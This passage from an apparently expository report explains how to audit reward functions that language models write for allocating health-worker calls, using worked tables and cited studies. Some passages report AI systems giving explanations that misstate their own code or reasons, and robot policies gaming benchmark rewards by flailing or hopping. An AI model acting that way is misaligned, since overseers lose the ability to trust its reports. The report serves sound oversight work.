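Booth and colleagues also found a problem with adjusting rewards by trial and error. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had tried another that did clearly better than their final choice under at least one of three standard learning algorithms. An official who keeps editing a reward until one simulation looks right runs the same risk of fitting it to the quirks of that simulation.

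Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised eight checks and applied them to the rewards in 19 published papers on self-driving cars. In 13 of the papers, the reward gave points for habits, such as staying near the centre of the lane, rather than only for outcomes. Rewarding a car for staying near the centre can discourage it from moving away from a pedestrian.

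One of Knox and colleagues' checks needs only arithmetic. The reviewer picks two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way and adds up the reward for each. For example, a car staying parked is better than a car setting off and crashing halfway. Of the nine rewards for which this could be calculated, seven gave the crash a higher total. The other two gave parking a higher total than the crash, but would still favor driving over parking at crash rates far above those the researchers estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US.

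These failure rates come from driving rewards, which combine many outcomes over a whole trip, so they are weak evidence about call rewards, which measure one outcome in one line of code. Knox and colleagues suspect that such flaws are common in other fields, but their evidence is anecdotal. The checks transfer more easily. One check is for missing outcomes, and the ARMMAN rewards leave out health, using engagement as a stand-in.

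A person reading the code can also look for two features that measure the same thing. Suppose a model treats both low income and low education as signs of poverty and adds a point for each. In the invented population of 100, group A then has a weight of 3, B and C have 2, and D has 1. Multiplying these weights by the uplifts gives priorities of 0.30 for A, 0.60 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.25 for D. The 20 calls go to B and C. Ten women in C get calls that the default reward would have given to women in D, although both groups have high incomes, and A still gets none.

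Better feedback seems to help people who tune rewards. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated spacecraft landing. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's preferred clip in each pair, and the total that their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well their weights agreed with the expert. If there are no ties, this score is

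```
(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs
```

so 12 agreements out of 15 would score 0.6. Spacecraft trained on the rewards from the group with the score landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group (p = 0.042). People with the score also reported a 30% lower workload, although they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. With five or six people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

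These three studies show that a reward's consequences are not always obvious, even to experts in reinforcement learning. However, none of the studies had people find faults in a reward written by a language model, and none involved sharing a resource among people.

### Two rewards that both read correctly

For the command "prioritise low-income mothers", a model could return either of these:

```
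R1 = s + s × low_income
R2 = s + 2s × low_income
```

Both pass all the checks on the code. They use the feature that the command names, every condition is possible, the signs are right, and low-income women have a weight of 2 or 3 compared with 1 for everyone else. In the invented population, however, they produce different allocations:

| Group | Uplift | Priority under R1 | Calls under R1 | Priority under R2 | Calls under R2 |
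|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low income, low education | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 10 |
| B: low income, high education | 0.30 | 0.60 | 10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| C: high income, low education | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| D: high income, high education | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.25 | 0 |

R1 doubles the weight, as in the earlier example, and leaves the default allocation unchanged. R2 passes the threshold of 2.5 (D's uplift divided by A's, or 0.25/0.10), which moves ten calls from D to A and lowers total engagement somewhat. The threshold doesn't appear in the code, and the command doesn't mention group D. The allocation also depends on the budget. With only ten calls a week, B would get them all under R1, R2 and the default reward.

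An auditor who knows the uplifts can use the arithmetic check from Knox and colleagues to tell R1 and R2 apart. For example, the auditor can compare giving ten calls each to B and A with giving ten each to B and D. R1 gives the first allocation 8.0 points and the second 8.5, while R2 gives them 12.0 and 11.5. If the official prefers the first allocation, R1 ranks the two in the wrong order.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) explains in general terms why such a reward looks right. People judge a reward by their beliefs about how the world works. In the paper's terms, a reward is "human-sufficient" if every policy a person expects from it would, under those beliefs, do what they want. It is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the real world would fail to do what they want.

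Suppose the official wants most calls to go to low-income women and assumes that every woman responds to calls equally. Under that assumption, R1 puts all of A and B ahead of C and D, and low-income women get all 20 calls, but in the actual population they get ten. R1 is therefore both human-sufficient and misspecified, and rereading the code would not change the official's mind.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that sometimes no reward can both look right and work. In their example, a robot has two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. If the supervisor has the switches mixed up, any reward that makes the robot press the correct one will look wrong. The official's case is easier, since any weight above 2.5 works in both pictures. But if calls had no effect on women in A, no weight would get them called ahead of D, and R1 would still look right. It therefore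 helps to show the reviewer the estimated uplifts next to the weights.

### What health workers see

Health workers may not be able to read Python, but they may know things that a programmer doesn't, such as whether a husband's phone is really hard to reach. A programmer can expand the code into a table of weights that anyone can read. The sentence "One engaged week of a low-income mother counts as much as two of anyone else's" completely describes R1.

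Priority2Reward relies mainly on charts. A health worker types a preference into a dashboard, and the tool generates four candidate rewards, simulates them and displays those the language model chose. Separate views show how calls and engagement are distributed across demographic groups, alongside the results of the default reward, and the worker can click through for more detail. The demonstration uses the same numbers of women and weekly calls as *Balancing Act* and simulates 12 weeks, with ten runs for each reward. Verma and colleagues report no test with health workers, so it isn't known whether they would notice a faulty reward or know what to do about it.

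A health worker who compared R1 with the default reward could at least see that the request had changed nothing, because the chart of calls by income in the invented population would look the same under both rewards.

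## Does the model's explanation match the code it wrote?

A model's explanation of its reward, called the rationale, can be wrong about the code. An auditor can check it by testing each of its claims separately. Errors matter because the rationale may be the only part of the model's answer that an official can read. No one seems to have measured how often rationales for allocation rewards match their code. Two studies of other software found mismatches between code and its description in about 2% and at least 11% of cases.

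### Claims about the code and claims about results

Suppose the model is given the command "prioritise low-income mothers" and writes R2, the reward that gives low-income women a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of 1. It adds this rationale: "Low-income beneficiaries get twice the priority of others, who keep their current chance of a call."

Anyone can run the reward function to see how much more an engaged week counts for a low-income woman. The claim that the other women keep their chance of a call is about results, so checking it requires a simulation. The model writes its rationale before any simulation has run, so this claim is a guess.

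Some words, such as "priority", are ambiguous. "Priority" might mean the weight in the code, the weight multiplied by the uplift, or the chance of a call. None of these meanings gives "twice" under R2. The ratio of the weights is 3. After multiplying by the uplifts, group A's value is 1.2 times group D's, and group B's is 3.6 times group D's. Half of the low-income women get a call, and nobody else does.

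The phrase "still prioritizing all" in the experiment's commands has the same problem. It is true of the code, because R2 gives every woman a positive weight, but false of the calls, because the 60 high-income women have no chance of getting a call this week.

### Checking a rationale claim by claim

The check has four steps:

1. Split the rationale into single claims, and mark each one as a claim about the code or about results.
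2. Write a test for each claim, with the value that would make it true, before looking at the code.
3. Run the tests, using the function for claims about the code and a simulation for claims about results.
4. List every feature that changes a woman's weight but appears in none of the claims.

For the claim about priority, taken to mean the weight, the test is short:

```
def reward(s, low_income):
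    return s + 2 * s * low_income

def weight(low_income):
    return reward(1, low_income) - reward(0, low_income)

weight(1) / weight(0)    # expected 2, actual 3
```

The mistake is an easy one to make. The code does contain a 2, but it adds that 2 to the 1 that every woman gets. In the invented population of 100, both claims fail:

| Claim | Test | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income women get twice the priority | Ratio of the weights | 2 | 3 |
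| Others keep their current chance of a call | Calls to group C, before and after | No change | 0 and 0 |
| Others keep their current chance of a call | Calls to group D, before and after | No change | 10 and 0 |

Each of the 40 women in D had a one in four chance of a call under the default reward and has no chance under R2. The default reward already uses all 20 calls, so low-income women can only get more if someone else gets fewer. An auditor could have suspected this loss without a simulation, but the simulation shows who bears it.

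The rationale happens to describe R1 correctly, the reward that doubles the weight on low income. R1 moves no calls, so the other women keep their current chance under it. If the official asked the model to correct the code to fit the rationale, the resulting reward would change nothing. A mismatch between the code and the rationale doesn't show which to correct, and only the official can decide that.

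R2 passes the last step because low income is the only feature in the code and the rationale mentions it. The worked example in Behari and colleagues' prompt fails. Its code gives a bonus to women who are in both the oldest age bracket and the richest income bracket, but the explanation beneath the code mentions age and engagement and not income. A woman of 55 has a weight of 2.1 if she is in the top income bracket and 0.1 if she isn't, so the omitted feature affects who gets help. Because the model reads this example before writing its own rationale, it may make similar omissions. The model is also told to explain how the function prioritizes the group in the command, which assumes that the function does prioritize that group.

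Running the function on every combination of features catches an omission like this. Changing only income might miss it, because income doesn't affect the weight the function gives a 30-year-old woman.

### How common mismatches are in other software

AI coding agents submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a description for human reviewers. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found a serious mismatch between the description and the code in 1.7% of them. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

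The score is rough. It compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed, and checks whether the types of file and task mentioned fit the change, so it would not detect a weight of 3 described as 2. In a human-labelled sample, it missed 45% of the mismatches, and about a quarter of its alarms were false.

Gong and colleagues also had people classify 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. Of these, 45.4% described changes the agent had not made, and 22.0% left out significant changes. Testing the claims would catch the invented changes, but finding the omissions would require listing what the description leaves out.

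Simply asking a language model whether a description fits the code works badly. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) found that a model with plain prompting flagged more than 90% of functions as inconsistent with their documentation, in large part because it treated ordinary gaps in brief descriptions as errors. Their improved method cut the share of flagged functions from 98% to 14% and raised the F1 score from 0.22 to 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed mismatches and false alarms. They estimate that at least 11% of the code and documentation pairs they studied contain a real error.

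An auditor of rewards could raise too many alarms in the same way. A rationale should mention every feature that changes someone's weight but needn't mention every number in the code, so the last step of the check lists only those features.

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether code matches its documentation by running tests instead of asking for an opinion. A language model lists the behaviours the documentation describes and writes a test for each one. If the code fails a test, the model writes new code from the documentation alone, and the tool runs the tests on that code. The tool reports a mismatch only if the new code passes a test that the original failed, and fails none that the original passed. This rule filters out most incorrect tests.

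One of the paper's examples is a function whose documentation wrongly said it ignored capitalization. GPT-4.1 mini usually found no inconsistency when asked directly, but a single test with "HELLO" and "hell" exposes the error.

Kiecker and colleagues tried CASCADE on 71 mismatches that developers had confirmed and on the 71 corrected versions. When CASCADE reported a mismatch, it was right 88% of the time. The same model, asked directly, was right 53% to 59% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. But CASCADE found only 21% of the mismatches. On a more realistic set, where one pair in ten was faulty, only 39% of its reports were right, compared with 10% to 20% when the model was asked directly.

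CASCADE's low detection rate should matter less for rewards. It misses a mismatch if none of its tests exposes it, but an auditor can run a one-line reward on every combination of yes-or-no features. Existing tests of generated rewards are much less thorough. For example, the pipeline in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) runs basic unit tests to check that the code works and that its output has the right shape and type.

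### Describing the code without seeing the command

A model's rationale can match its code even when the model has misread the command. If a model decides that "technical challenges" means speaking Gujarati, it may write a reward that favours Gujarati speakers and describe it accurately. The blind reverse check is designed to catch this error. A second person or model receives the code and the list of features, but not the command or the rationale, and describes in a sentence or two whom the reward favours and by how much. The auditor then compares this description with the command. The reader must not know the command, because someone who does can easily believe the code carries it out, whether or not it does.

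For R2, a good blind description would be "An engaged week counts three times as much for a low-income woman as for anyone else." This identifies the right group and corrects the number in the rationale. A careful reader would report that the rewards requiring a woman to be in two age brackets at once favour nobody. R1 would pass this check too, although it reallocates no calls.

The auditor can also run the check in reverse, as CASCADE does, by giving someone only the rationale and asking them to write the reward. From "twice the priority", most people would write R1, whose weights differ from R2's.

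Comments and variable names in the code can mislead a blind reader, so the auditor should remove them or replace them with neutral ones. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write rewards for simulated robots. The model first writes a design idea and then the code. Because the code can differ from the idea, the model then rereads the code and rewrites the idea to match. Leaving out this step lowered performance by 4% on a walking task and by 17% on a robot-hand task.

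In one example, two robot hands pass an object to each other. The model's rewritten idea includes a "smoothness penalty to promote fluid motion". The code has a term with that name, but it subtracts 0.01 times the distance between the hands, which does not measure motion. The model seems to have based its description on the term's name rather than on what the term calculates.

That model was also checking its own work, and a judge from the same model family may share its mistakes. Models trained in similar ways are likely to interpret an ambiguous word the same way or make the same numerical error. A fresh conversation removes the command and the earlier answer, but not the tendencies learned in training.

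The closest evidence comes from *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026). Freedman and Toni asked models from four families to choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most. They then fitted a statistical model to each language model's earlier choices to estimate which attribute drove each new choice. The statistical model correctly predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute the language model named matched the estimated driver only 61.0% of the time.

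They also asked the same language model, in a fresh context, to score how decisive each attribute was. Its top-scoring attribute matched the estimated driver 61.3% of the time, which was almost no improvement. The estimates are uncertain, and similar accuracy does not prove that both methods failed on the same cases. Still, this result is a good reason to have a person or a model from another family write the blind description, and to settle disputes by running the code.

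### When a true description hides the reason

A rationale can also describe the code correctly without giving the real reason the model wrote it that way. One generated reward for "technical challenges" uses the same two numbers, 0.1 and 2, as the prompt's worked example. A rationale that stated both numbers would be accurate, but if it added that the model chose 2 to express a "slight preference", that claim would probably be false, because the model more likely copied the number from the example. Running the function cannot show why the model used 2.

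The reason for the weight doesn't affect the calls made under this reward, because the planner uses only the code. It matters for the next command, because if the weight of 2 came from the example, changing "slight" to "strong" may not change it. Misdescribing the code is therefore a more urgent problem than misstating the reason, and it is easier to detect.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces people. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers use indirect tests. The results can vary with the task and the model, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

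*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that there is little reason to trust models' explanations of themselves, because a model has no access to the internal processes behind its output and may give a misleading reason to please the user. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs, and argues that models' explanations do help. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) also reaches a positive conclusion. It compares the weights that specially trained models reported for different attributes, for example when choosing a condo, with the weights estimated from 5,000 of their choices.

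The evidence closest to an allocation decision is less encouraging. In *Whose Alignment?* (2026), language models made credit decisions for an organisation whose past decisions partly depended on whether the applicant was a foreign worker. Claude labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but weights fitted to the models' actual decisions showed that the models relied on it less than the organisation did. An official who read only the stated reasons would have misjudged how much it counted.

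One way to test a stated reason is to change what it refers to and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small open models that answered questions by choosing among several short profiles. When a model gave a missing fact, such as a date of death, as its reason for rejecting a profile, Rastogi inserted a sentence with that fact or, as a control, an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

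For three models choosing among four profiles, the missing fact shifted the choice more than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, p = 0.021). The result was not statistically significant with three other models or with six profiles. The irrelevant sentence also had more effect in the rejected profile than in one the model had not mentioned, which shows why such a test needs a control. About 32% of the specific reasons were false because the profile contained the fact that the model called missing. An auditor could have caught those errors by reading the profile, just as running a reward function exposes a false claim about its code.

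The auditor could test the suspicious 0.1 and 2 the same way, by replacing them in the worked example with, say, 0.3 and 5 and requesting the reward again. If the new reward uses the new numbers, the model is probably copying them. As a control, the auditor changes something irrelevant in the prompt instead. Each version needs several runs, because a model's answers can differ from run to run, and even removing a comma from the prompt can change them.

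Behari and colleagues found no significant gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before the code. Scores after reflection averaged 0.85 with written reasoning and 0.92 without it, and 13 of the 16 scores were lower with it. The largest drop, from 0.97 to 0.62, was for the command to favour the bottom 12.5% of incomes.

These scores measure the allocation, so they don't show whether the written reasoning matched the code. The worked example in the prompt shows that the two can differ even when people write both. According to its reasoning, only older, richer women should earn any reward, but the code below it also gives everyone else 0.1 points.

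## Who gains and who loses when the reward is simulated?

A simulation can show which groups gain and which lose when a generated reward replaces the default, including groups not named in the command. In the invented population, R2 triples the weight on low-income women and raises their gain by a third. It also takes every call away from the 40 women in D and lowers the total gain by 27%. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues found a similar side effect using ARMMAN's data, where a reward for the command "Prioritize agents with low income" also lowered the benefit to highly educated people.

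### How to run the audit

The auditor compares the two rewards on the same people with the same number of calls:

1. Fix the population, the weekly budget of calls and the number of weeks.
2. Compute the policy under the default reward and under the generated reward, using the same planner for both. If the planner is a trained neural network, train several networks for each reward.
3. Simulate both policies, and also simulate the population with no calls at all.
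4. Repeat everything with many random seeds, the numbers that set the simulation's chance events.
5. For every group, record the number of women, the calls they get, their gain over the run without calls, and the gain per woman. Include groups that the command didn't name and combinations of features.

If the auditor leaves out the run without calls, most of the difference between two rewards is hard to see, because the results for both include the weeks that women would have listened anyway.

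A group that loses in this comparison loses phone calls from health workers but still receives the health information. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), a simulation study with ARMMAN's data, explains that every participant gets the same automated messages whether or not a health worker phones her. She can also request a call through a free missed-call service.

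### The outcome table for R2

The invented population has exact uplifts and a one-week horizon, so simple arithmetic can replace the simulation. The arrows run from the default reward to R2.

| Group | People | Calls | Gain in engaged people | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low income, low education | 30 | 0 → 10 | 0 → 1.0 | 0 → 0.033 |
| B: low income, high education | 10 | 10 → 10 | 3.0 → 3.0 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
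| C: high income, low education | 20 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| D: high income, high education | 40 | 10 → 0 | 2.5 → 0 | 0.063 → 0 |
| All low income | 40 | 10 → 20 | 3.0 → 4.0 | 0.075 → 0.10 |
| All high income | 60 | 10 → 0 | 2.5 → 0 | 0.042 → 0 |
| All low education | 50 | 0 → 10 | 0 → 1.0 | 0 → 0.020 |
| All high education | 50 | 20 → 10 | 5.5 → 3.0 | 0.11 → 0.060 |
| Everyone | 100 | 20 → 20 | 5.5 → 4.0 | 0.055 → 0.040 |

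Low-income women now get all 20 calls, but they gain unequal amounts depending on education. The better-educated quarter (B) gain 0.30 per person, about nine times the 0.033 that the rest (A) gain. An official who looked only at the income rows would see a success and miss this difference.

The total falls because each of the ten calls moved from D to A adds an expected 0.10 engaged people instead of 0.25. The education rows also change, although the command didn't mention education. Highly educated women lose 45% of their gain. The table only shows how large A's gain and D's loss are, and the official has to decide whether the gain is worth the loss.

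### Totals, shares and rates

The choice of measure can change which groups appear to gain. Behari and colleagues report each group's share of all engaged weeks, so a large group has a large share under any reward. A group's share can also rise when nothing has changed for its members, because other groups have fewer engaged weeks.

For example, if each of the 100 women has a 40% chance of becoming engaged next week without a call, the expected number of engaged women is 40 with no calls, 45.5 under the default reward and 44 under R2.

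| Group | Share of engaged women, default | Share, R2 | Change in gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.4% | 29.5% | +1.0 |
| B | 15.4% | 15.9% | 0 |
| C | 17.6% | 18.2% | 0 |
| D | 40.7% | 36.4% | −2.5 |

The shares of B and C rise because the total is smaller. Nobody in C gets a call under either reward, and the same ten women in B get the same ten calls under both. D still has the largest share after losing all its calls, because it has the most members.

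Verma and colleagues report totals instead, and two of their sample tables show that totals and shares can disagree. The command was to focus on people with high education. One candidate reward subtracted a point for each education level, so every woman got the same reward whether she was engaged or not, which gave no reason to call anyone in particular. The other rewarded only the engaged weeks of graduates. The total for postgraduates was 60.9 under the first reward and 65.9 under the second. Their share was 7.1% under the first and 6.9% under the second, because the other groups' combined total was higher by a larger proportion. An auditor would therefore conclude that postgraduates did better under the second reward when comparing totals, but worse when comparing shares.

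The gain per person avoids both problems, because it doesn't depend on the size of the group or on what happens to anyone else's total. But it doesn't show how many people a row describes. B's gain of 0.30 per person applies to only ten women, so the table also needs the group sizes.

The same choice affects how large a loss looks. R2's loss of 1.5 engaged women is 27% of what the calls achieve under the default reward but only 3.3% of all engaged women. In *Balancing Act*, rewards from the Decision-Language Model lowered total engagement by 6.2% on average compared with the default. Total engagement includes weeks in which women would have listened without a call, so the calls probably lost a much larger share of their benefit.

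### Side effects on groups the command did not name

In their low-income example, Verma and colleagues compare how much people at each income and education level benefit under the default and generated rewards. Low-income people gain under the generated reward and highly educated people lose. Verma and colleagues note that the user is probably unaware of this loss, which they attribute to correlations between features. If educated people tend to earn more, a reward that moves calls towards people with low incomes also moves calls away from educated people.

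Correlation is probably only part of the explanation. The study uses synthetic call effects, and in all three ARMMAN datasets the researchers set calls to work better for women with more education. The default reward favours women who respond well, so it would tend to give educated women many of the calls, and any new priority has to take from those calls. The size of the loss therefore depends partly on the researchers' assumptions.

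Another sample table supports this reading. It comes from a fully synthetic population in which the researchers drew each person's three features independently. The command favoured people with low values of one feature. The language model chose a reward that counted only the lowest fifth of values over a milder one that gave everyone some weight. Compared with the milder reward, this choice raised the favoured group's total from 113 to 178 and lowered the total for the next group up from 137 to 55. People with the lowest values of a second feature, which the command didn't mention, lost 22%. In these populations, calls work better for people with low values of that second feature, so they lose when a strict reward stops calls from going to whoever responds best.

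To measure such shifts, the paper uses the earth mover's distance. Imagine each group's share of the benefit as a pile of earth. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. For categories in a natural order, with neighbours one step apart, the formula is

```
distance = Σ | F_default(k) − F_generated(k) |
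```

where F(k) is the combined share of categories 1 to k, and the sum runs over all the categories. Moving 10% of the benefit from the highest of seven education levels to the one below it gives a distance of 0.1. Moving it to the lowest level gives 0.6. For features with no order, such as language, the auditor can treat all categories as equally far apart, and the distance is then the share of the benefit that changes hands.

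Under R2, the share of the gain that goes to women with low education rises from 0 to 1.0/4.0, or 25%. Because there are only two education levels, one step apart, the earth mover's distance is 0.25. The auditor should always state the denominator of these shares. If it is all engaged women, including the 40% who need no call, the low-education share rises from 44.0% to 47.7%, and the same change in calls gives a distance of only 0.04.

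The distance also omits the direction of the shift, so moving a quarter of the benefit away from women with low education would give 0.25 as well. Because it compares shares, it would be zero if everybody's gain fell by half. It works best as a signal that the auditor should check the full table.

Verma and colleagues averaged the distance over all features that the command did not mention, using 18 commands on the ARMMAN data. Rewards from the Decision-Language Model had an average distance of 0.302. Adding a request to keep other groups' benefits unchanged reduced this measure of side effects only to 0.276, and the average change for the favoured groups went from a 6.8% gain to a 0.3% loss. The average distance fell to 0.099 when the researchers calculated the distance for each of 20 candidate rewards and used it as one factor in choosing between them.

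### Which groups to include

An audit's result can depend on where the auditor draws the boundaries of each group. In one set of tests, every command favoured two groups, such as people with low incomes and older people, without giving cutoffs for either. When only the most extreme bracket of each feature was counted, the Decision-Language Model's rewards raised the two groups' benefits by a combined 6.2%. When the two most extreme brackets were counted, the result was a 0.5% loss, and with three it was an 8.7% loss. Some of the gains of people inside the narrowest definition of "low income" apparently came from people just outside it. An audit should therefore report neighbouring brackets separately.

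Combinations of features also matter, as the difference between A and B shows. An audit can limit their number by starting with the combinations the programme already uses. *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* (2024) describes ARMMAN's risk score, which adds a point for each of three disadvantages: schooling that ended before the tenth grade, a household income of 10,000 rupees or less, and not owning a phone. An illiterate woman who doesn't own a phone but has a household income above 10,000 rupees scores 2. According to Jain and colleagues, ARMMAN has found that such scores correlate strongly with eventual health outcomes, so they are a more useful basis for rows than an arbitrary pair of features.

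Before the planner ranks anyone, the deployed system described in *SAHELI for Mobile Health Programs in Maternal and Child Care* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) leaves out women who have not listened to any message in the past six weeks, since many of them have a wrong number or are not pregnant. If poorer women lose phone service more often, this rule excludes them more often, but an outcome table that covers only the remaining women will not show this. The table should include a row for the women the rule excludes.

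The system also sorts women into 20 clusters by how they listen when they receive no calls, and everyone in a cluster shares the same probabilities. The simulation therefore cannot show that two women in the same cluster respond differently, even if one of them shares her phone with her husband. Two groups may gain equally in the table because the model treats them as identical. Because such models use demographic features to predict engagement, *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* warns that researchers must compare them for bias and discrimination.

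*Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024) reports that no demographic data exist for the people who use Kilkari, a voice-message service for mothers, so the researchers could only cite earlier work, which found that more marginalised listeners benefit from more attempts to deliver each message. Without such data, no one could write a reward that favours low-income women, but a reward based on listening habits could still harm them unnoticed.

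### What fairness audits of restless bandits have found

Researchers broke down restless-bandit results by group before language models began to write rewards. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) compared policies that maximise total reward with policies designed to treat groups more equally. One of the paper's three settings is a maternal health programme with 200 simulated people in three groups. The researchers varied which group made up 60% of the population so that the result wouldn't depend on one mix. They ran each policy for 20 rounds with 25 random seeds and measured inequality between groups with the Gini index, which is 0 when every group does equally well and rises towards 1 as the gap widens.

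Across all three settings, the more equal policies lost at most 15% of the total reward and were two to four times as equal. Unlike a generated reward, these policies target equality directly. R2 loses 27% of the calls' benefit and still leaves a ninefold gap between A and B, although the 15% is a share of the reward and the 27% a share of the gain, so they aren't strictly comparable.

Jain and colleagues compare calls and listening for each risk group. Both measures are needed because a group can get many more calls but barely listen more. They also looked at individual women and found that their hand-written reward left most high-risk women with no chance of a call, which no group average would have shown. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) cites related work on avoiding "starvation", where the planner never chooses some arms (here, people). A column for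 the share of each group with no chance of a call would reveal this problem.

That column would separate two situations that look the same in R2's table. A has 30 women and gets ten calls. If the planner breaks ties at random, each woman in A has a one in three chance of a call. If it breaks them by registration number, ten women are certain to get a call and twenty have no chance. R2's table shows a gain of 0.033 per person in both cases.

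### Small groups and chance

Random variation between simulation runs can easily be larger than the effect of a reward. With the 40% baseline, the number of engaged women in the invented population typically varies by about five between runs, while the default reward and R2 differ by only 1.5 on average. After ten separate runs of each, the estimated difference would have a standard error of about 2.2, so the auditor might well conclude that R2 is better for total engagement.

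The simulation reduces this error by drawing one random number per woman each week and using it under both rewards. A woman whose treatment doesn't change then has the same outcome in both runs, so only the ten women in A who gain a call and the ten in D who lose one can contribute to the difference. Ten pairs of runs give a standard error of about 0.5. Without shared random numbers, the same precision would take about 190 runs under each reward.

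Some rows describe very few people. In the sample tables by Verma and colleagues, the income bracket from 25,001 to 30,000 has a total of 2.6 under one reward and 2.8 under another. Later weeks count for less in these totals, so a single woman engaged in all 12 weeks would add about 7. The rise of 8% could come from one woman listening slightly more. Merging such a row with its neighbour makes the figure more stable but could hide a real loss.

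Testing many rows is likely to produce false alarms. The published feature list for the Decision-Language Model has 36 visible categories. If a reward had no effect on any of them and the auditor tested each at the usual 5% level, about two would appear to change by chance. Testing all 544 pairs of categories from different features would produce about 27 false alarms. To reduce these, the auditor can use the first set of runs to pick out suspicious rows and then test only those rows with new random seeds.

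Statistical significance means less in a simulation than in a trial because extra runs are easy to add, and with enough of them even a trivial difference becomes significant. It is better to decide in advance how large a loss per person would matter, then run the simulation until the standard error is well below that.

Averages over runs can hide failures too. Behari and colleagues reported the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs. This is sensible for comparing methods because it keeps a few strange runs from distorting the result. An auditor should also look at the worst quarter, since the programme will have only one policy, which could come from a badly trained network.

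None of this accounts for errors in the estimated uplifts, which would be hard to check with field data. In the field trial of SAHELI's scheduling method, the overall improvement over no calls was only just significant (p = 0.044), so an improvement within one income bracket would be very hard to confirm.

Language models also write different rewards for the same command. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of methods that use language models to write rewards for robots, a model wrote eight rewards from one prompt for teaching a robot arm to press a button. All eight passed the code checks, but the trained robots' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

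An outcome table therefore applies to only one piece of code, so a new reward for the same command needs its own table. Generating several rewards for a command and comparing their tables is still useful. If the rewards help very different groups, the command is probably ambiguous, and the official should clarify it before choosing one.

### What a table cannot reveal

A policy can score well on the chosen measure by doing something nobody wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested this with simulated robots. Two of the paper's authors watched 257 video clips from 22 tasks without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated whether the robot completed the task and how natural its behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched what they expected.

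The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two sets of ratings put the clips in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| Comparison | Completion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| One rater and the other | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Raters and benchmark score, all clips | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Robot arm tasks (Meta-World) | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Robots assisting a patient (Assistax) | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Humanoid robots (HumanoidBench) | 0.26 | not reported |

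On the two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs. To check whether this was an accident of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The task's score didn't reflect the pain this would cause.

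The study is small, with only 24 clips that both people rated for completion and only 17 that both rated for naturalness. The raters were also authors, so they knew what the study was about. Their modest agreement on naturalness makes the exact correlations uncertain, but it hardly matters for the clearest failures, such as hopping backwards, which few people would call a good way to walk.

An allocation policy has fewer ways to go wrong than a robot because it only chooses whom to call. But its outcome table also reduces behaviour to a score, the number of engaged weeks. The table doesn't show whether one woman got a call every week while her neighbour got none, or whether a health worker phoned only after a woman had missed the messages about giving birth. It also counts scheduled calls, even if they don't reach the woman. In SAHELI, health workers try each woman up to three times, and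 a woman who shares a phone may be harder to reach.

People would still need to look at the results even if a language model judged them. In the robot study, Claude Opus 5 both wrote the rewards and rated completion from images. It was least accurate on policies with high benchmark scores, which an automated search would be most likely to keep. Its ratings of those policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. The same weakness could affect the Decision-Language Model's choice between candidates.

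Reading individual call histories is a practical equivalent of watching the clips. The auditor could draw a few women at random from each group that gained or lost, list their simulated calls and engagement week by week, and go through the lists with a health worker. The lists would make it obvious if one woman received ten weekly calls, which the outcome table does not distinguish from one call each to ten women.

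## How should gains to one group be weighed against losses to another?

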